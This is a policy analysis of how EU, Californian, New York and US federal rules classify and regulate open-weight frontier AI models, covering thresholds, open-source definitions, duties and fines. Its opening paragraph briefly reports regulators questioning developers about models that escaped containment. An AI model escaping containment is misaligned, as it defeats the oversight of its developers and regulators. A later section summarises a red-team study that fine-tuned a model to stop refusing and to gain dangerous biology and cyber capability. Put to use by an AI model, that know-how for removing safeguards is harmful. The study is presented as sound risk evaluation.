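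The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation, qualified alert or decision on a rebuttal, though developers may have argued rebuttals in private. The scientific panel's members only took office in June. They have since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The AI Office has nonetheless begun to treat some developers as upper-tier. Its first requests for information, on 24 August, included extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office.

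For now, entry to the tier depends largely on what developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these reports, including claims about compute and evaluation results.

### What others could make the model do

A benchmark score measures the version of a model that its developer tested. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and train it further, so the evaluator has to estimate what the most capable hostile user could turn it into.

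OpenAI published a test of this kind when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power and OpenAI's own training tools, and tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in two fields.

They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous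 capability.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its internal safety framework in both fields, so it concluded that gpt-oss was below that level too. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly better than other open-weight models, and it did not substantially advance what such models could already do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

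This is much better evidence than a test of the model as shipped, because it measures what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. But OpenAI has a stake in the result, and the test covered only two fields and used 2025 training methods. Attackers can apply later methods to the same weights, so the estimate can become too low. A regulator that relied on such a test would need a margin for future improvements, and there is no agreed way to calculate one.

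Cost is another difficulty. OpenAI already had training systems built for its commercial models and staff who knew how to use them. A small laboratory may be able to train a strong model cheaply but lack the people to attack it properly, and a weaker attack would give a more reassuring result. Regulators could deal with this by having a public body do the fine-tuning before release, which would also remove the conflict of interest.

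The Commission's guidelines don't clearly require this evidence at the classification stage. They refer to a model's achieved or expected capabilities and its expected tool use, but don't mention fine-tuning by hostile users. A developer could therefore support a rebuttal with scores for the released version of an open-weight model, even though users can modify that version.

### Company revenue and spending

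California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets thresholds for both training compute and company revenue. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The New York legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue reflects what a developer has built less directly than compute spending does, because a developer that gives its model away may sell very little. Two laboratories could therefore train equally capable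 models and fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one of them published its weights.

Revenue also lags behind capability. A start-up that earns $100 million in 2027, releases a frontier model in early 2028 and earns $900 million that year would not count as a large developer until January 2029. By then, people could have been downloading the model for most of a year.

The affiliate rule stops a rich company from avoiding the revenue threshold by placing its laboratory in a small subsidiary. For example, Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would avoid the heavier duties only if its Qwen models stayed below the compute threshold. An independent start-up with low enough revenue could avoid those duties even if its model exceeded the compute threshold.

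In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the main trigger for regulation should be a company's characteristics, such as its total spending on AI research and development, rather than thresholds for individual models. They think much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, including how it protects its research, what it does with unreleased models, and whether it looks for problems. A threshold for a single model captures little of this and goes out of date when training methods change. Spending is also hard to hide from auditors, and a high enough spending threshold would exempt small companies.

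This argument is persuasive for duties that concern a company's general conduct, such as protecting whistleblowers or securing its computers. It is much weaker for the decision to publish weights, because once a model is public, the risk no longer depends on how well its developer is run. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold according to the goal of the policy, and being ready to replace the metric as well as its value. Revenue is a sensible metric if the goal is to put costs on developers who can afford them, but a law meant to examine dangerous weights before release will miss some of them if it exempts developers with little revenue.

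### A small laboratory with a strong open model

A hypothetical independent laboratory trains a sparse model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. The model performs about as well as the best closed models from six months earlier. The laboratory earned $80 million last year and has 2,000 registered business customers in the EU.

| Trigger | Result for this laboratory |
|---|---|
| EU compute presumption | Not covered, at half the threshold |
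| EU test of high-impact capabilities | Perhaps covered, depending on the reference model, but with no clear duty to notify |
| EU presumption based on reach | Not covered by its own customers; the status of other hosts' customers is unclear |
| EU designation | Covered if the Commission acts, probably after release |
| California and New York | Not covered, on compute or revenue |
| Total research spending | Probably not covered, if the line is set to spare small companies |

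None of the automatic triggers clearly applies to this laboratory. If it had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP instead, the EU would presume systemic risk and California would treat it as a frontier developer, but its revenue would still be too low for California's stricter tier.

The usual defence of this outcome is that small developers can't afford the same compliance work as Google. That justifies excusing them from long reports and annual audits, but not from a test of dangerous capabilities before an irreversible release, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer earns less. The cost of the test is a real obstacle, but a government could pay for it or run the test itself. The EU currently relies on designation, which depends on the Commission noticing the model in time.

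### US federal action on particular models

The federal government has taken a less formal approach. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

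This approach lets officials respond to what a model can do without waiting for it to cross a fixed threshold, but developers can't tell in advance which models will attract attention. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the government was still withholding details of the framework. There appears to be no published criterion for when an open-weight model would fall under it.

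By contrast, the export rules that the government has published generally exempt open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and explicitly excluded weights that a developer had published. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce those controls. US export regulations also generally exclude software that is already available to the public, so ordinary export controls stop applying to an open-weight model at about the point when it can no longer be recalled.

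The order could make Anthropic's models unavailable for nearly three weeks because Anthropic controlled access to them. The same order would have a comparable effect on an open-weight model only if it reached the developer before publication. A 30-day preview could give officials time to issue one, but the preview is voluntary, and a laboratory outside the United States has little reason to take part.

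## How much a developer must release to count as open source

Standards differ on how much a developer must release, so a model can count as open under one but not another. A developer could avoid the January 2025 US export controls by publishing only its model's weights. The EU AI Act's open-source exemption also depends on the licence, the price and some public documentation. The Open Source Initiative asks for more, including the training code and a detailed account of the training data.

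### Publication under the 2025 US export rule

The US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which controlled closed models above 10^26 FLOP, did not cover published weights. US export law treats software as published when anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. A developer could therefore keep the training code and data secret, and even charge for copies of the weights.

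The rule was meant to keep advanced models away from rival countries, but a company could need permission to sell its weights to one foreign customer while being free to post them online without it. Few developers would have given away a leading model to avoid an export licence, since the model is worth far more than the cost of the paperwork. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

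### The rights a licence must grant

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from documentation on the theory that an open model is already transparent. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence counts as open source only if it grants four specific rights.

| Right | What the licence must allow | What the developer can still require |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone can obtain the model for free | Identity checks for safety, if they don't unfairly exclude people, for example by country |
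| Use | Anyone can use the model without charge | Attribution, and narrow bans on dangerous uses |
| Modification | Anyone can alter the model | No payment or other restriction |
| Distribution | Anyone can pass on the original or an altered version | Credit, a copyright notice, and the same or comparable licence terms |

The guidelines are not entirely consistent about restrictions on use. One paragraph permits no restrictions except those on attribution and on the terms of redistribution. A later one lets developers prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the prohibition is proportionate and doesn't single out particular users. A ban on designing biological weapons would presumably be allowed, but a ban on anything the developer considers harmful might not be, because it isn't based on objective criteria.

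### What counts as payment

The Act's requirement that the model be free applies to more than the download price. A developer loses the exemption if academics can use the model for free but companies must pay, or if users have to buy support or training to get access. It also loses the exemption if the model doesn't work without a paid service, or if people can use the model only on the developer's own website and the site charges for access or shows advertisements.

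If people must provide personal data to get the model, the Commission treats this like a charge, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. A developer whose sign-up form feeds a marketing list could therefore lose its exemption.

Developers of a free model can still sell optional support, plug-ins, or a premium version with more features. They can also sell API access, a common way to earn money from open weights, if the weights are free to download elsewhere, because the guidelines object to paid hosting only when it is exclusive. The Commission also disregards payments between microenterprises, which under EU rules are firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets.

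### What must be public

A developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and usage, all clear enough for others to use and modify the model. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into other software.

None of this requires the developer to publish its training code, training data or full test results. Weights released with no explanation would fail, but adding a competent user guide and a description of the architecture would be enough.

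### Four releases under the EU's conditions

The table below applies these conditions to four hypothetical releases. Each model is below the systemic-risk tier, and each developer has published the weights and the required information.

| Release | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 licence | Yes | The licence grants all four rights and asks for little more than credit and notices |
| Free, but companies with many users need another licence | No | The right to use the model depends on the user's size |
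| Research use only | No | The licence forbids commercial use |
| Free under an open licence, with optional paid support | Yes | The model works fully without the support |

Meta's Llama licences belong in the second row because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence from Meta. Almost no company is that large, but the guidelines have no exception for restrictions that affect few people. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) likewise lists Llama 2 as a model that neither the EU nor the Open Source Initiative recognises as open source.

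Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is harder to classify. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name in their product, but they don't need another licence. The European Commission's guidelines allow attribution requirements but disqualify "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds". Displaying a name is closer to attribution than to a usage restriction, so the licence probably qualifies as open source, but the Commission does not appear to have ruled on it.

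Failing these conditions breaches the Act only if the developer also skips the paperwork from which qualifying developers are exempt. Meta can release a model under any licence it likes, provided it does that paperwork.

### What the exemption removes

An exempt developer does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build the model into their products, or, if based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission keeps these two duties because an open licence reveals little about what data a developer used or whether it respected copyright.

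The technical documentation is the most important of the three for oversight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists its contents as the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and the Act also requires the results of the developer's tests. Only some of this is public when a model qualifies as open source. The developer of a closed model must record how it trained and tested the model and show the AI Office that record on request, but the developer of an equally capable exempt model need not keep the record or publish the same facts.

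The AI Office can still ask an exempt developer for information, but the developer may not have a complete and current file. This matters most for models just below 10^25 FLOP, because the file would record the computing resources used, which the AI Office needs to know to check the model's tier.

The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models at all. Open weights let outsiders examine a model, but they don't show that its developer checked for dangerous capabilities before release, when it could still have withheld the model. Meta would owe full documentation for Llama 3.1 405B even if it switched the model to an Apache licence. DeepSeek-V3, which is more capable but was trained with less compute, could remain exempt unless the Commission classified it as a systemic-risk model.

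A later designation would require an exempt developer to produce documents that it had been free not to write. Reconstructing a training run after the fact is difficult, so a careful developer would keep most of the records anyway. The exemption therefore saves a company near the frontier less work than it first appears to.

The guidelines describe no application or approval process for the exemption, so developers judge for themselves whether they qualify. Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, recommends that a body such as the AI Office issue guidance to ensure that anyone claiming the Act's open-source exemptions meets published criteria. Baker, a co-founder of the Mozilla project, is worried about "openwashing", which means marketing a product as open while withholding important parts of it. The 2025 guidelines already supply most of the criteria for models, so routinely checking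 who meets them would be more useful than writing another definition.

### Stricter and looser definitions

The Open Source Initiative's board approved an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to the initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), a developer must release the weights, the code used to build and train the system, the code used to create the dataset, and the training data. If the developer can't distribute the data, it can provide information detailed enough for others to reproduce it.

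The organisation calls this alternative "data information". It exists because some data is legal to train on but not to republish. Patients may let a hospital train a medical model on their records without agreeing to have them published. EU copyright law allows some training on protected works, but this permission doesn't cover redistributing them. Large datasets also tend to contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the organisation doesn't think that discovering it later should change a model's status.

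The extra material is most clearly useful in research. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study of Ai2's OLMo in which researchers inserted new information into the training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved during training, because the final weights alone would have let them study what the model knew but not how it had learned it.

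Singapore's framework for generative AI is stricter about data. According to Qiu and colleagues, it says an open-source model should come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it from scratch. The framework is voluntary, so a developer that falls short loses no legal exemption. Qiu and colleagues find that companies often use the term more loosely, for models whose weights are available under a non-proprietary licence, even if the licence restricts commercial use. They also mention a US bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that raises a possible exemption for open-source models without defining "open source".

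| Standard | What must be public | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| US export rule of 2025 | Weights | Everything else |
| Common industry usage | Weights, sometimes with commercial restrictions | Everything else |
| EU AI Act | Weights, architecture and usage information | Training code, and data beyond the required summary |
| Open Source Initiative | Weights, code, and data or a detailed account of it | Data that the developer can't legally share |
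| Singapore's framework | Everything needed to retrain the model | Nothing needed for retraining |

All of these standards sort models into open and not open, but others grade them. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* explains that the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three tiers. The lowest covers the model and basic documentation, the middle one adds the code, and the highest adds the training data.

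Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* describes a numerical score. Assessors rate each component from 0 to 3, average the data ratings for pre-training and post-training, and add everything up to a maximum of 18 points:

openness score = (points ÷ 18) × 100

Access to data and the licence for it account for up to 6 of the 18 points. A developer that disclosed everything except its data could therefore score at most about 67 out of 100, so withholding data lowers a model's score on the index but does not make the model count as closed.

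The Open Source Initiative rejects grading as a way to define open source. It points out that Linux and BSD have different licences but both qualify as open-source software, and it wants a similar minimum for AI. That minimum may change. The organisation's *Open Source AI Salons* (November 2026) reports on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

### Models that claim to be open

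In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose developers described them as open. They assessed each system on 14 criteria covering what the developer had made available, how well it had documented the system, and how people could access and use it. They rated each criterion open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0), and linked each rating to public evidence so that others could challenge it.

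Their comparison of the models BloomZ and Llama 2 illustrates the method. BigScience, the research collaboration behind BloomZ, published the model's training code and documented its training data in detail. Meta published scripts for running Llama 2 but no training code, and described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Users had to complete a consent form to download Llama 2's weights, and nobody outside Meta could examine the human feedback used to fine-tune it. Meta nevertheless announced Llama 2 as open source.

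BloomZ is also an example of a model that can qualify as open source under one standard but not another. Its weights carry a licence that prohibits certain harmful uses. The AI Act's guidelines may allow this as a safety measure, but the Open Source Initiative requires unrestricted use and would probably exclude it. So a model whose developer discloses nearly everything can fail a strict definition because of its licence, even though the EU's test can admit models with much less disclosure.

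Roughly the bottom third of the text generators released their weights but little or no detail about anything else. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere had models in the lower ranks, while OLMo, BloomZ and AmberChat (from the research project LLM360) ranked highest. Most models in the bottom half had only generic descriptions of their training data. Among the image generators, Stable Diffusion was much more open than the rest, so outsiders had been able to audit its training data and had found deeply problematic content.

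Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weighted all the criteria equally in the overall scores, so a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the data used to train the base model. They chose this for simplicity and acknowledge that other weightings could suit other purposes. A regulator would probably give the training data more weight and the availability of a convenient software package almost none. The finding about the bottom third is more robust than the overall scores because it doesn't depend on the weighting.

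The criteria also give a rough measure of how little the EU's exemption requires. Suppose a developer published only the base and fine-tuned weights, a full description of the architecture and a good model card (a standard summary of a model), all under an open licence. It would score about 5 out of 14 and could still be exempt.

In February 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched an expanded version of their tracker as the European Open Source AI Index, a public resource that also covers code, video and audio. The July 2025 edition ranked about a hundred text models, with OLMo first, DeepSeek-V3 23rd, Kimi K2 55th and Llama 3.1 67th. The most capable open-weight models were therefore still some way below the top, though their ranks differed widely.

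European developers have not always done better. In May 2025 the European Open Source AI Index's editors judged that OpenGPT-X, a German project, fell short of its own claims of openness. In December they wrote that Mistral 3 helped European organisations keep control of their data but set no new standard for openness, according to the index's news page. The editors were still maintaining the site in summer 2026.

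### Whether to raise the bar

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that a test based on the licence or the weights rewards developers for releasing the part of a model that is hardest to interpret. They compare this to fair-trade coffee, which began as a way to give farmers better terms. In their account, large companies weakened fair trade once the label became useful for marketing. They also fear that well-funded companies will benefit from calling themselves open and leave less money for projects that disclose more. Their evidence for this is thinner. They saw some smaller developers abandon their own models to build on those of Meta and Mistral, but the cost of training alone could explain that.

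The objection to a higher bar, as Baker reports it, is that very few models, if any, would meet it today, because copyright, privacy and data protection make it impractical to demand all the training data. The Open Source Initiative tries to solve this by requiring a description of the data instead, but none of the releases that Mozilla checked included one that met the requirement. Commercial developers have good reasons to withhold a detailed list of sources, because competitors could use it to build a similar model and copyright holders could use it to work out whom to sue. The exemption saves only a modest amount of paperwork compared with those risks, so it is unlikely to persuade a company to reveal its data.

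But even if no commercial developer tried to meet the bar, those that fell short would have to keep the technical documentation, and the AI Office could see how they had trained and tested their models. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the exemption. If the EU wants to encourage more openness, an exemption that nobody tries to qualify for is useless, but if it wants to avoid asking for information that is already public, it makes sense to exempt only the few developers who have published that information. The main burden would fall on small laboratories, which would have more forms to fill in, and some might decide that releasing a model in Europe was not worth the trouble. Qiu and colleagues model this choice formally, and a later section returns to it.

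Public funding is probably a stronger incentive than an exemption from paperwork. Baker proposes that the EU use the Open Source Initiative's definition as a minimum for projects seeking public funding, and offer more money and computing time to those that reach higher tiers of the Model Openness Framework. A grant, unlike the exemption, could cover part of the cost of documenting a dataset. Grants would have less influence on companies like Meta and Alibaba, which can pay for their own training.

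The EU could apply the exemption to each piece of information separately. A developer that had published its architecture would not need to describe it again, but would still have to file its training records and test results unless those were public too. Filing them in confidence with the AI Office would avoid republishing copyrighted data or helping competitors. This fits the transparency argument better than the current all-or-nothing rule.

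The drawback is more disputes about whether a partial disclosure is good enough. A single criterion is easier to apply, and developers need to know whether a model will qualify before they release it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reply that a single criterion also gives lobbyists a single target. A short checklist could avoid most of both problems, because the AI Office would only have to check whether each required item was public, without calculating a score.

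## Duties above the thresholds and the fines behind them

The EU requires little of exempt open-source developers and much more of developers whose models pose systemic risk, but both face the same maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California and New York impose lighter duties on fewer developers and cap their main penalties at between $1 million and $3 million. South Korea's largest fine is about $21,000.

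### What each tier owes in the EU

Every provider of a general-purpose model needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. Providers outside the open-source exemption also need documentation, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out the safety duties for systemic-risk models.

| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model |
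|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation, and information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

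Copyright holders in the EU can refuse to let others mine their work for data, and a provider's copyright policy must include using state-of-the-art technology to find and respect these refusals. For an open-weight developer, this may be the most demanding of the basic duties, because it restricts training data as well as requiring documentation.

The provider must tell companies building on the model enough about its capabilities and limitations for them to meet their own duties under the Act, but can withhold trade secrets.

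A downstream modifier who becomes a provider owes the same documents, but only for the modification. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the European Commission treats the modified version as one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the EU market on or after that date. Providers of older models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, have until 2 August 2027. They don't have to retrain an old model if retraining is impossible, or if information about the training data is missing or disproportionately difficult to find, but they must explain the gap in their copyright policy and training summary. The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026.

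### Systemic-risk duties once the weights are public

Article 55 imposes the same four duties on open and closed models. Evaluation is the duty least affected by publishing the weights. The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider can do nearly all of this before release, and outsiders who have the weights can repeat it afterwards.

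The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. Mitigation is harder for an open-weight model because users can remove its safeguards. The measures most likely to last are those the provider takes before publication, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data, releasing a weaker version, or withholding the weights.

In its guidelines, the Commission considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification will change the model's systemic risk if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This implies that the provider may have to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. The guidelines do not spell this out, but a risk assessment that ignored such fine-tuning would give the Commission little information about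 an open-weight model.

The duty to report serious incidents is poorly suited to open-weight models. Providers must track these incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The AI Office counts as serious any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider of an open-weight model has no logs of other people's use, so it will usually learn of an incident from a journalist, a researcher or a victim, if at all. It will also have few corrective measures to offer.

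The cybersecurity duty fits open-weight models worst. The provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and the AI Office treats the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident. The provider would therefore have to report a theft that happened a week before the weights' planned publication, even though anyone could download the same file for free once it was published. The duty still makes sense for weights that the provider has not published, such as a version without safeguards, and for protecting the official download from tampering.

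### The code of practice

Article 55 requires "an adequate level" of cybersecurity, which leaves developers unsure how much is enough. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. According to the European Commission, its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few with systemic-risk models.

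A developer that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 until a harmonised European standard is available. A standard would offer stronger protection because following it creates a legal presumption that the developer complies, which following the code does not.

Developers can sign some chapters and decline others, but they lose the benefit of signing for the duties in the chapters they decline. An exempt open-source developer has little use for the transparency chapter, because the exemption already removes the documentation duties. A developer without a systemic-risk model can follow the safety chapter voluntarily.

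The main advantage of signing the code is an easier relationship with the AI Office. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code. Other developers must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, for example with a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the code. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

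Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for infringing the Act, but not for breaking a commitment in the code alone. However, a signatory that ignores the code loses its simplest way to show that it has complied with the Act.

Signing the code can also reduce a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code when it sets the amount, but the guidelines state only that the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor if the developer has implemented them, depending on the circumstances. Neither text gives a percentage, so a developer can't work out in advance how much signing would reduce a fine.

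In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission noted that it could approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The Digital Omnibus removed that power from Article 56 in 2026, so the code can no longer gain more legal force this way. The Commission can still set common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

### What Article 101 punishes

The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

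- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act
- fails to supply documents or information on request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as recalling a model
- refuses the Commission access to a model for evaluation

The first item covers every duty in the table above, from publishing a training summary to testing a systemic-risk model. The other items cover obstruction, and they also apply to exempt open-source developers. A developer with almost nothing to document could therefore face the maximum fine for sending the AI Office a false compute figure.

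The maximum depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

maximum fine = the larger of (3% × turnover) and €15 million

The maximum fine is the percentage of turnover when turnover is above €500 million, and the fixed amount otherwise.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount is proportionate and appropriate. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice or in response to a request for measures. Article 101 includes no scale of typical fines, and the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider of a general-purpose model yet.

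Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The provider can appeal the fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. A developer that is merely late with its paperwork is unlikely to receive a large fine without warning.

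Article 101 probably does not allow periodic penalty payments, which grow for each day or other period that a breach continues. The term appears only once, in the sentence on setting "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The clause empowering the Commission mentions only fines, and the article sets no daily rate or limit. The EU's Digital Services Act has a separate article authorising periodic penalty payments. The phrase in Article 101 looks like a drafting leftover, though only the Court of Justice could settle the point.

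A daily charge would matter most when a developer refuses to cooperate, because the amount it owes would grow each day until it complied. Under Article 101, duration is one of the factors in setting a fine, so a longer breach can lead to a larger fine, but only up to the maximum. The article leaves open whether the Commission could fine a developer again if the breach continued after the first fine.

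### The maximum fine for three developers

The following hypothetical developers have each committed an infringement that falls under Article 101.

| Developer | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology group | €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion | 3% |
| Start-up | €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| Research non-profit | None | €0 | €15 million | Not applicable |

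Relative to turnover, the maximum fine is ten times as high for the start-up as for the technology group. The non-profit could be fined more than its annual budget. If the non-profit's model qualified for the open-source exemption, it would have few duties, but it could still face the same €15 million maximum for failing to publish a training summary. The proportionality requirement should keep the actual fine far lower.

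Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, caps a small or medium-sized company's fine at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. Article 101 has no equivalent. If it did, and the start-up qualified, the start-up's maximum fine would fall to €1.5 million. The same rule would reduce the maximum for a developer with no turnover to zero, so the Commission could not fine it.

Turnover is also a poor measure of what an AI developer can pay. If the start-up had raised €1 billion from investors, a €15 million fine would be 1.5% of that. Open-weight developers are especially likely to have more funding than sales.

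The maximum fine for a subsidiary depends on whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention parent companies. If a subsidiary with €50 million in turnover published a model on behalf of a group with €100 billion, the maximum would be €15 million based on the subsidiary's turnover and €3 billion based on the group's. The Commission would presumably argue for the higher figure.

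### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One example is a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

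All frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, have a few basic duties. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model, covering seven items such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A normal model card would contain most of these. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report it.

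Large frontier developers, which have revenue above $500 million, must also publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. The company must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also add summaries of its risk assessments to the transparency report. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.

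A large frontier developer that breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.001% for one with $100 billion. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, and it would take fifteen maximum penalties to reach 3% of $500 million. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature.

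Smaller frontier developers owe the basic duties, but the $1 million penalty does not apply to them. An employee can sue any frontier developer that retaliates, and the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. But the law has no fine for a start-up that trains an enormous model and skips the transparency report. The EU's maximum fine, by contrast, is heaviest relative to turnover for the smallest companies.

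SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the transparency report requirement. The framework's cybersecurity section only has to cover unreleased weights, which avoids the problem with the EU's version.

Some of the law's definitions fit open-weight models less well. A critical safety incident includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury, but an open licence usually authorises users to modify the weights. The developer would still have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, whoever modified the model.

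The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from sources other than foundation models. A developer therefore can't rely on a common version of the marginal-risk argument, that its model's dangerous answers don't count because a rival's open-weight model would give the same ones.

The law sets no maximum level of acceptable risk. Large developers write their own frameworks, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer doesn't follow its own. A company whose framework lets it publish a dangerous model's weights can do so without breaking the framework. This gives companies a reason to promise little. The main check is that anyone can read and criticise the frameworks.

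### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendments that gave it its current form, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* closely follows California's law. It has the same two tiers of developer, the same transparency report and framework, and the same wording on deployment and unreleased weights. The main differences are in reporting and enforcement.

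| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement from large developers |
| Contribution to the regulator's costs | None | Shared among large developers |
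| Power to add reporting rules | No broad power | Yes |

As in California, the main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The Attorney General enforces them, and the law gives private citizens no right to sue (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

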